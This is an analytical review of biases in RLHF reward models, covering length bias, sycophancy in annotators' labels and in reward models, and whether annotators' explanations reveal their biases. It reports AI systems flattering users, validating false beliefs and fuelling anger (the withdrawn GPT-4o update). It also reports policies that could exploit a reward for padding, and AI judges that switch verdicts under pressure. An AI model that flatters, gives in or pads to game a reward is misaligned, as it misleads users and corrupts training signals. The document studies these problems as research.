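People seem to prefer longer answers mostly for their content, since they usually chose the unpadded answers in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The same people might well choose the longer of two naturally written answers, because its extra words are more likely to be useful.

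Premise 1 fails for some tasks. In mathematics, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that incorrect answers were significantly longer than correct ones for every combination of model and dataset it tested. Models may write more on questions that are too hard for them, or the additional reasoning may introduce errors, and the study could not establish which. Either way, a reward for length would be a poor guide to correctness. The premise is best limited to open-ended questions, and even for those it is a tendency with many exceptions.

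### What a length correction removes

Premise 2 matters in practice because many remedies for length bias remove the correlation between length and reward. A small example shows how this affects a reward model that had no bias to begin with.

Suppose useful content k and padding p vary independently from answer to answer, with equal variance. An answer's length is k + p and its true quality is k. The slope of the line that best predicts quality from length is:

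slope = Cov(k, k + p) / Var(k + p) = Var(k) / (Var(k) + Var(p)) = 0.5

Each extra unit of length therefore predicts half a unit of quality. Now take a perfect reward model, whose reward is exactly k. Its scores correlate with length, so a developer might conclude that it is biased and subtract the part that length predicts:

k − 0.5(k + p) = 0.5k − 0.5p

The corrected reward has no correlation with length, but it gives half a point per unit of content instead of one, and it subtracts half a point per unit of padding. Suppose answer A has two more units of content than answer B and three more units of padding. The perfect reward model scores A 2 points higher, while the corrected reward scores B half a point higher.

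Things don't improve much if the reward model did have a bias. Let its reward be k + bp, where b is between 0 and 1 and measures how much it pays for padding. The slope of reward on length is then (1 + b)/2, and subtracting it leaves:

(1 − b)/2 × (k − p)

After the correction, the ranking of answers is the same for every b below 1. A model that rewarded padding half as much as content now ranks answers exactly as the perfect model does after its own correction. The correction lowers the correlation between that model's reward and true quality from 0.89 to 0.71, and in this example it lowers the correlation for every b below 1. If the model had rewarded padding more than content, the result would be worse still, because (1 − b)/2 would be negative and the corrected reward would rise with padding and fall with content.

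The corrected reward still has an advantage, because a policy trained on k − p gains by adding content and cutting padding, while one trained on k + 0.5p can gain by padding. Some penalty for padding is also reasonable if readers dislike it. However, the corrected reward also penalizes answers whose useful detail needs many words around it.

The correction also removes more of the credit for content when length is a better guide to it. If content had three times the variance of padding, the slope would be 0.75 and the corrected version of the perfect reward would be 0.25k − 0.75p.

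### Evidence from real reward models

Some recent reward models penalize length in a harmful way. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, a language model rewrote the correct solutions, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. One recent reward model had scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 81.2 percent of the time, and after the rewriting this fell to 56.2 percent. For another, the rate fell from 84.9 to 71.0 percent. An older model's rate rose from 49.5 percent, which is about chance, to 83.7 percent, because it favored the longer solutions. The rewriter had instructions to add explanation and context, so the additions weren't pure padding, and it is hard to see why they should make a correct solution worse than a wrong one.

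The same study illustrates Eisenstein's distinction. The rate at which one of the recent models chose a correct solution fell from 75.2 to 67.7 percent when that solution was longer. Yet on a general benchmark, its scores correlated positively with length, at 0.27. A developer who looked only at the correlation might have added a stronger length penalty to a model that already penalized length too much.

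Raw correlations can also exaggerate the bias. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimated the causal effect of length on reward by having a language model rewrite each answer twice, first to change its length and then to change it back. It compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting also tends to fix typing errors and tidy the format. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average reward between long and short answers suggested. One reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed, and it may have started to penalize complex answers. Even so, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured padded answers more often than people did, so a real bias remains.

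A fall in accuracy after correcting for length has several possible explanations. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation between length and reward went from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to chance. Length might have been real evidence of quality, or it might have been a shortcut that also worked on the test comparisons, where annotators also tended to choose the longer answer. Balancing usually means discarding comparisons too, so part of the loss could come from having less data. A form of data augmentation in the same study cut the correlation to 0.35 without lowering accuracy, which suggests that about half of the correlation was unnecessary for predicting human choices.

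To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues split the test comparisons by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. They trained a small model to predict reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1 to 69.8 percent. Accuracy fell from 80.7 to 73.6 percent where annotators had chosen the longer answer, and rose from 56.9 to 65.7 percent where they had chosen the shorter one. Answers selected with the corrected model won 72.6 percent of length-adjusted comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 68.3 percent before the correction. For this reward model, much of the reliance on length was a shortcut. A gap of about eight points remained between the two groups, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that a correlation of exactly zero is the right target.

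They also found that reward rose almost in proportion to length below about 100 tokens, then levelled off or even dipped. The simplest length penalty, a fixed deduction per word, would therefore be too small or too large for many answers. It may also push the policy towards other biases, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines.

### What "ignore length" should mean

Researchers still describe length as something a reward model should ignore. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's internal representation into a part that determines the reward and a part for irrelevant attributes, such as length. They require the reward to be independent of those attributes, and give the example of a mathematical solution whose length changes while its quality stays the same.

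Such a requirement can mean two things. It can mean that the score should stay the same when someone changes an answer's length but not its content. In the example with k and p, a reward of k satisfies this, because changing p doesn't affect k. It can also mean that scores should be statistically independent of total length across the dataset. A reward of k fails that test, since answers with more content are longer.

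Premise 3 is right about the second reading and wrong about the first. An instruction not to reward extra words as such is sound, and it still lets a reward model score long answers higher for their content. Fein and colleagues adopt a similar standard. They want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, but they say they are not aiming for neutrality about length overall.

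Because length is partial evidence of quality, marking it as irrelevant, as Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez marked the grey squares, would repeat the mistake of the length correction if the penalty covered total length. Annotators also can't point to length at a particular place in a response, as they can with padding or useful content. They can mark a sentence that repeats an earlier point, or write, "Response 2 is longer only because it adds the dosage, which the user needs." Neither a preference label nor a length penalty contains this information.

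The annotator has to be specific, though. "Response 2 is more detailed" could describe a padded answer as well as a substantial one, and a reward model trained on many such comments could learn to associate length with praise. It would take experiments to find out whether training on critiques reduces reward models' bias toward verbose answers.

### A difference of degree

A defender of the analogy can reply that classifiers faced the same difficulty. Negation and word overlap are among the best-known shortcuts in language research, but a good classifier needs both. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the doctor. Replacing a shared word with an unrelated one, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", usually removes the implication. The goal was always to stop classifiers from relying on overlap alone. On this view, length in reward models differs from many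 classifier shortcuts only in degree.

The reply is correct, and it weakens any claim that reward models are a special case. It also changes which classifier results are relevant. Explanations helped most clearly with cues that researchers had planted and that were irrelevant to the label, such as the grey squares or the length of a factual claim. Results were weaker for necessary features, such as word overlap in the HANS test set. Highlighted words did not reliably help there, and neither did written rationales when training data was plentiful. The planted cues were also much stronger than the natural ones, so relevance to the label may not be the only reason for the difference.

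Necessary features also make success harder to measure. A researcher can test reliance on a director's name by swapping names and checking that the prediction stays the same. That test doesn't work for negation, because removing "not" should change the prediction. Researchers need examples in which the feature is present and the label varies, but these differ in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2 percent of the high-overlap pairs in HANS where one sentence did not follow from the other, and on 93.6 percent of such pairs in ordinary data. HANS contains constructions that are rare in the training data, so the low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on a shortcut.

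Tests of length bias have the same problem. Padding an answer also changes its style and information density, and may add a fact by accident. A reward model's score for the padded version partly reflects those changes.

### Length preference without annotators

Reward models may prefer longer answers for reasons beyond annotators' own preference for length, so better annotation may not be a complete remedy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides some evidence of another source. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them, from none to half. He then measured how strongly the rewards correlated with the length of 17,104 test answers.

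Randomly swapping labels weakens any preference for length in them. If annotators chose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, swapping 30 percent of the labels would reduce that to 54 percent. Yet the reward models' scores correlated more strongly with length as more labels were swapped. The Pearson correlation was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10 or 20 percent swapped, and 0.29 with 30 percent swapped.

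When half of the labels are swapped, they are pure noise. At that point the Pearson correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which only compares the order of the answers, reached its highest value of 0.39. Wu concludes that a model trained on noise still orders answers by length. The often-quoted rise from 0.16 to 0.39 compares two different measures, so the increase in the Pearson correlation as the share of swapped labels rises to 30 percent is more reliable evidence.

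One explanation is that length is easy for a model to detect. As noise hides the subtler signs of quality, the model learns whatever it still can, and even a weak preference for length may be enough. That can't explain the result with random labels, where there was nothing to learn. There, the tendency must come from the underlying language model or the training procedure, though it could also be partly chance, since random labels might as easily have produced a preference for short answers. The reward models were small, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected by noise.

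If reward models rely on length when they can't learn enough about content, explanations could help even where annotators don't prefer longer responses. A comment that identifies the useful sentence makes the content easier to learn from, much as highlighting "superbly acted" made the film classifier less likely to rely on the director's name.

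## Sycophancy as a bias in the preference labels

A reward model can prefer long answers even when its training labels don't favour them. Sycophancy, by contrast, may come from the labels themselves. Annotators may choose agreeable answers over true ones, and a reward model that favours agreement may then have accurately learned their preference.

Two different failures can therefore produce the same sycophantic score. Take a question on which the user holds a false belief, and a pair of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. Let P* be the probability that careful, well-informed judges would choose the agreeing answer, P the probability that the actual annotators choose it, and P̂ the probability that the reward model predicts. The model's total error splits into two parts:

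P̂ − P* = (P̂ − P) + (P − P*)

The first bracket measures how far the model's predictions are from its labels, and the second measures the bias in the labels. Suppose careful judges would choose the agreeing answer 10 percent of the time, the annotators choose it 60 percent of the time, and the model predicts 75 percent. Of the 65 percentage points of error, 15 come from the gap between the model's prediction and the labels, and 50 come from the labels' bias. More data or a larger model could bring the prediction down from 75 to 60 percent, but nothing in the labels would bring it down to 10.

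The objection that annotators have biases of their own can now be stated in premises.

1. Annotators sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a true one.
2. A reward model that fits their choices well reproduces this preference.
3. So fitting their choices better can't remove it.

If the premises hold, sycophancy is harder to correct with explanations than the film-review classifier's reliance on directors' names. A classifier that ignored the director's name could fit the film-review labels about as well as one that relied on it, so explanations only had to steer training towards the better of the two. But a reward model that ignores agreement with the user fits biased labels worse than one that rewards it. Minimising the label loss therefore encourages sycophancy, and even a perfect explanation has to counteract that effect. The same problem can arise with classifiers, for example when annotators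 of hate speech are biased, but explanations have helped most clearly on tasks whose labels were mostly correct.

Asking more annotators doesn't solve the problem either. A majority vote improves accuracy only if each annotator is more likely than not to choose the true answer. If each of five independent annotators instead has a 60 percent chance of choosing the agreeable answer over the true one, the majority chooses the agreeable answer 68 percent of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue more generally in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that random errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias does not. Their example, which they offer as a hypothesis to test, is that stressful working conditions might shift what annotators reward.

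### What annotators reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, concise, empathetic or in agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

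Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much the feature counts. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that adds up the features, so the regression is a small reward model whose weights anyone can inspect. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices on held-out comparisons, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 percent.

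Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features of annotators' choices, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. With all other features equal, a single feature moved the probability of an answer being chosen from 50 percent to about 56 percent at most, a difference of roughly 0.24 points in reward. Annotators also favored truthful answers, but because the effects add up, an agreeable answer with a few other small advantages could be chosen over a true one.

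The regression is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem. GPT-4 had to judge which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which should be measured separately. An answer that respects a user's stated preference for vegetarian recipes is a better answer, and some of the measured effect may come from annotators rewarding answers like this.

The researchers' test with misconceptions avoids that ambiguity, since every user in it is wrong. They showed crowd-workers the persuasive agreeing paragraph next to a correction that explained the user's mistake, and collected five choices for each pair. They had sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. The easiest include "sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest include the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States.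 Like the reward model, people tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose.

These crowd-workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up. Their mistakes probably came more from ignorance and persuasive writing than from a wish to please. A search engine might help an annotator who doesn't know which state grows the most peaches choose correctly, but one who knows the truth and still prefers the kinder answer needs different instructions.

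The reward model's errors had at least one source besides missing knowledge. When Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same model selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently use some information about truth that its ordinary scores underweighted. This result doesn't show whether the labels caused the underweighting or the model learned poorly from them.

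### From choices to rewards

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give Premise 2 a precise form in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind, give direct evidence about how much more reward agreement should get than correction.

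If annotators choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair with probability p, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward gives:

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing agreement. It is zero when p is 50 percent, positive when annotators lean towards agreement and negative when they lean towards correction. Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs for the prompt gives:

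mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

Shapira and colleagues use the average on the right as their measure of annotator bias. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, the bias equals the gap in mean reward. For example, if annotators have a 60 percent chance of choosing the agreeing response in every mixed pair, that response's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

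Winning most of the comparisons is not enough to produce such an advantage. Suppose ten agreeing answers each face the same correction. Nine are plausible and win with a probability of 0.6. The tenth is so absurd that it wins with a probability of only 0.01. The average log-odds are:

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

Annotators choose the agreeing answer in about 54 percent of these comparisons, yet agreeing answers have the lower mean reward because they score much lower in one comparison and only slightly higher in nine others. The reward therefore may not favour agreement on average, even when annotators choose it most of the time.

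The average can also be falsely reassuring. Nine of the ten agreeing answers still score above the correction, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer would keep one that agrees. Shapira and colleagues use the average because it predicts the effect of weak optimization pressure, but the highest scores matter more as the pressure grows.

Real choices rarely follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the researchers also derived a lower bound for a reward model that fits imperfectly:

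gap in mean reward ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference between the annotators' probabilities and the model's on mixed pairs, and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average log-odds are 0.41, an average error of 2 percentage points reduces agreement's guaranteed advantage by 0.22, to about 0.19 points. An error of 5 percentage points reduces it by 0.56, so no advantage is guaranteed. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the annotators' average log-odds favoured agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scored correction slightly higher. Premise 2 is therefore safe if the reward model fits its labels closely, but becomes less safe as the fit loosens.

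Annotators can be biased towards agreeing with the user without favouring either side of a dispute. If half the users in a dataset think a policy works and half think it fails, an annotator who always sides with the user will endorse both views equally often. Balancing the dataset by viewpoint would therefore not remove this bias.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in existing reward models. In some prompts, the user asks a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters,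 scored all 128.

The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A general rule that agreement is good would have produced a much higher rate, so whatever these models learned depends heavily on the question.

The figure of 30 to 40 percent could overestimate sycophancy. An instruction to support the user also makes an answer warmer and more assertive, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Tests that insert an agreeing phrase into an otherwise unchanged answer come closer to isolating agreement. Some of the prompts are also poor tests. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, and agreeing seems to do little harm.

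The experiment measured rewards, not annotators' choices. Biased labels would produce a positive gap, but so could a small reward model trained on good labels if it hasn't learned whether muscle turns into fat. The mathematics shows that biased labels lead to a biased reward when the fit is close, but not that every biased reward came from biased labels.

### Users as raters

Developers also learn from users, who judge answers to their own questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

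The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

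The episode supports premise 1 for users' ratings, though OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the new signal. Its account also counts against a sweeping version of the objection. If the primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, then some of what developers train on favours correction, and the source of the labels matters a lot.

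Controlled experiments give mixed evidence about what users like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a quarrel in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either supported or criticized the narrator. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflicts with it were also about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. A later version in *Science*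 (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments and 2,405 participants.

Users seem to dislike being challenged more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In a separate factual test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

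Participants rated the accurate version less satisfying than the default (a mean of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), less respectful and less trustworthy. But they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views in more than 70 percent of tests. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how it was expressed, so a warmer version that was equally accurate might have done better. The discussions concerned opinions, so participants never had to choose between a true and a false answer.

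Very strong flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged answers about personal and workplace conflicts. The answers ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. People rated the quality of neutral or affirming answers higher than that of critical ones, but their ratings fell for the two most sycophantic levels. In most conditions, they also found the most flattering answers less warm.

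If annotators follow this pattern, they reward moderate validation, and a reward model whose scores keep rising with flattery fits their labels poorly. It has extended the trend beyond the range where it holds. Better fitting could correct this part of the problem, and so might explanations, because an annotator who finds an answer gushing can easily say so.

### Judging answers to one's own questions

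Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why an annotator might prefer agreement. The annotator may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, whether or not the user is right, or may share the user's mistake, so that the agreeing answer seems true. They conjecture that the second reason is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, which they call author-coupled labelling, and that such labelling leads to more sycophantic rewards and policies.

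An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 percent of people hold some misconception. Those who hold it choose the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30 percent of the time. With independent annotators, agreement wins

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

of the comparisons, and correction gets the higher reward by about 0.41 points. If the users who stated the misconception judge the answers themselves, all of them hold it. Agreement then wins 80 percent of the comparisons and leads by about 1.39 points. Nobody in the example has changed their opinion or their standards, and the only difference is who gives the label.

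The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer an indirect check, because some participants judged answers about a stranger's conflict and others judged answers about their own. If a personal stake greatly strengthened the preference for agreement, the second group should have favoured sycophantic answers more strongly, but both groups rated those answers about 9 percent higher in quality. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the experiments also differed in format. One used a single written answer and the other a conversation, and participants in the first had to rate some things from the narrator's point of view. A proper test would randomly assign the same answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent annotators.

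### Sycophancy before preference training

The objection depends on the assumption that sycophancy enters through preference labels. A policy can also acquire it earlier, in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92 percent as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four others and left one unchanged.

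These results make it hard to attribute most of the sycophancy in those models to preference labels. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the developers had trained the policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A policy that already agrees most of the time also has little room to become more sycophantic, even if the comparisons are heavily biased. Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning, but pointed out that training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it.

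Different forms of sycophancy may begin at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a suggestion shifted the probability of each answer, since a model may keep its answer only because it was very sure of it. Every pretrained model shifted towards answers suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning a correct answer after a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was largely absent from pretrained models but occurred in every model with later training.

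Giving weight to a professor's opinion is often sensible, so some of what Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models is ordinary use of evidence. They also review earlier studies that trace sycophancy to pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a still larger study, compares 741 saved model versions from 30 lineages and cites a finding that one model began to follow suggested answers within its first few billion tokens of pretraining. There is now good evidence that at least some deference begins early in training, but the contribution of preference labels probably varies with the model and the form of sycophancy.

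An early origin would matter for reward models too, because developers usually build them from language models that have already been pretrained and often fine-tuned. A reward model could start with a tendency to treat the user's claim as evidence, and keep it wherever the comparisons are too few or too noisy to correct it. It would then be sycophantic because it had failed to learn the annotators' preference, even if they consistently preferred the truth. Explanations have corrected this kind of failure in classifiers, and an annotator's note that the user's claim is false would give the model information that the choice alone does not. Where annotators themselves chose the agreeable answer, whether explanations help depends on the reasons they give.

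## Whether annotators' explanations reveal their own biases

Suppose a user writes that humans use only ten percent of their brain, and an annotator chooses the answer that agrees. The developer then asks the annotator to explain the choice. What a reward model can learn from the explanation depends on whether the annotator knows the reason for their choice and how they describe that reason.

An annotator may know the reason for their choice and state it: "I chose Response 2 because it takes the user's side." The label is still wrong, but the developer can now find and remove it. If the developer instead trains on the comment unchanged, the reward model learns that taking the user's side is a good reason to prefer an answer.

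An annotator who doesn't know why they preferred a response may invent a reason, such as "Response 2 is clearer and more detailed." That description may even be accurate. The reward model then learns from the label to favour answers that agree with the user, and from the comment to attribute its choice to clarity. A generative reward model trained on many such comments could write sensible critiques and still reach sycophantic verdicts, which would make the bias harder to notice.

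An annotator may also know that they chose a response because it agrees with the user, and present this as a merit by writing "Response 2 is supportive and respects the user's view." The label and the explanation then both favour agreement, so training on the explanation strengthens the bias. The developer can't discard every comment that contains "supportive", because support is a real merit in an answer to someone who is grieving.

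Explicit admissions of bias would have to be very common to correct the labels. In the earlier example, annotators chose the agreeing answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, and careful judges would have chosen it in 10. Suppose the developer drops every comparison in which the annotator admits to rewarding agreement. If annotators admit it in 6 of the 60, agreeing answers still win 54 of the remaining 94 comparisons, or 57 percent. Annotators would have to admit it in more than 20 for answers that correct the user to win a majority, and in about 56 for the agreeing share to fall to 10 percent.

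### Reasons that people invent

Wu cites a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by working out a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their minds. If so, annotators will readily cite normal reasons for liking an answer, such as accuracy or clarity, whether or not these affected their choice.

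The experiment doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected mistakes, and other psychologists have since defended verbal reports as evidence. Position is also an unusually implausible reason for liking stockings, whereas people often want detail, so an annotator who prefers a long answer could easily say so.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants immediately noticed only 13 percent of the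 354 swaps, and at most 26 percent when every later sign of detection was counted. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces were very different than when they were similar.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Independent raters found the reasons participants gave for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had, while others described the face they had originally picked. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it.

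Choice blindness shows that people can invent a convincing reason without realizing it. They may not do this when explaining choices they really made, because they may remember what they liked. Still, a confident, detailed explanation is poor evidence that an annotator knows what caused their choice.

### Swapped preferences between AI answers

Wu adapted the card trick to preference data. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's dataset and explained half of their choices. For four of those explanations, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected. Thirty-nine participants reported none.

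One question asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, which is bright in the morning sky. The explanation page then showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant wrote that it "provides specific and accurate information".

The 91 percent figure does not mean that participants invented 91 percent of their reasons. Wu sorted the explanations by the answer they referred to:

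| Content of the explanation | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reports that this is not the chosen answer | 18 |
| Refers to the answer the participant had chosen | 69 |
| Refers to the swapped answer | 42 |
| General praise that fits either answer | 71 |

Only the 42 explanations that refer to the swapped answer are clear inventions. In the 69 that refer to the original choice, participants apparently wrote from memory while looking at a different answer. The 71 general ones, such as "Good response. I like it", give a reward model nothing to learn from, and the same would be true of a sincere comment like this about an answer that hadn't been swapped. Language models first sorted the explanations, and Wu reports that all their classifications were then checked by hand.

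Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a final questionnaire although they had not objected to any swap at the time. This makes little difference for training data, because an annotator who notices a mistake and stays silent leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice it.

The experiment has limits as a model of real annotation. Participants saw only the swapped answer while explaining, whereas professional tools often keep both answers on the screen, which makes a swap easier to spot. Participants also had to write something before they could continue. Wu did not test sycophantic preferences, for example with questions in which the user holds a false belief. The results therefore show that annotators can defend a preference they did not express, but not whether they would recognize that they had chosen an answer for its agreeableness.

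### AI judges

AI judges could write the explanations instead, as GPT-3 did for Ludan and colleagues. Wu tested 15 models from eight providers on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model, matter-of-factly, that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first described one answer as unhelpful and repetitive. After it was told that it had preferred this answer, it praised the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

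Wu then repeated the test with models that had given their choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the 15 models. The largest reported jump was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected the claim nearly every time. Some models had apparently relied on their own written reasons to work out what they had chosen, while others could go back to the answers.

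Social pressure had a much larger effect. The message correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly, the median rate of switching was 91.4 percent. Switching can be reasonable when two answers are close, and newer models may switch less often. Even so, an AI judge that sees an annotator's choice before writing its critique may defend that choice.

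### Biased labels in hate-speech detection

Biased labels occur both in preference data and in hate-speech detection, where a classifier labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal. So they don't set reward models apart from classifiers.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets and estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. Classifiers trained on the labels reproduced the pattern. One wrongly marked 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language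 Detection Datasets*, found evidence of racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

The 46.3 percent counts errors against the annotators' own labels, so any bias in the labels themselves comes on top of it.

An honest explanation would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Sap and colleagues give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless. A public toxicity detector gave it a score of 95 percent. An annotator who considered the sentence offensive would highlight "ass", truthfully showing their reason. Training on that highlight would teach the classifier to penalize the dialect more directly.

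Giving annotators more information before they chose a label changed their judgments, even though they didn't have to explain their choices. Sap and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Without extra information, workers rated 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English as offensive to someone. The figure fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1 percent when they mentioned the author's likely race. The share that workers found offensive themselves fell from 26.9 to 18.0 percent when the instructions mentioned race, while the smaller fall when they mentioned dialect could have been due to chance. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

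### Human highlights and bias against communities

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) tested explanation supervision on this kind of task. Three workers labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts and highlighted the words that justified any hateful or offensive label. The researchers then trained classifiers to match the highlights with their attention weights, which control how strongly each word contributes.

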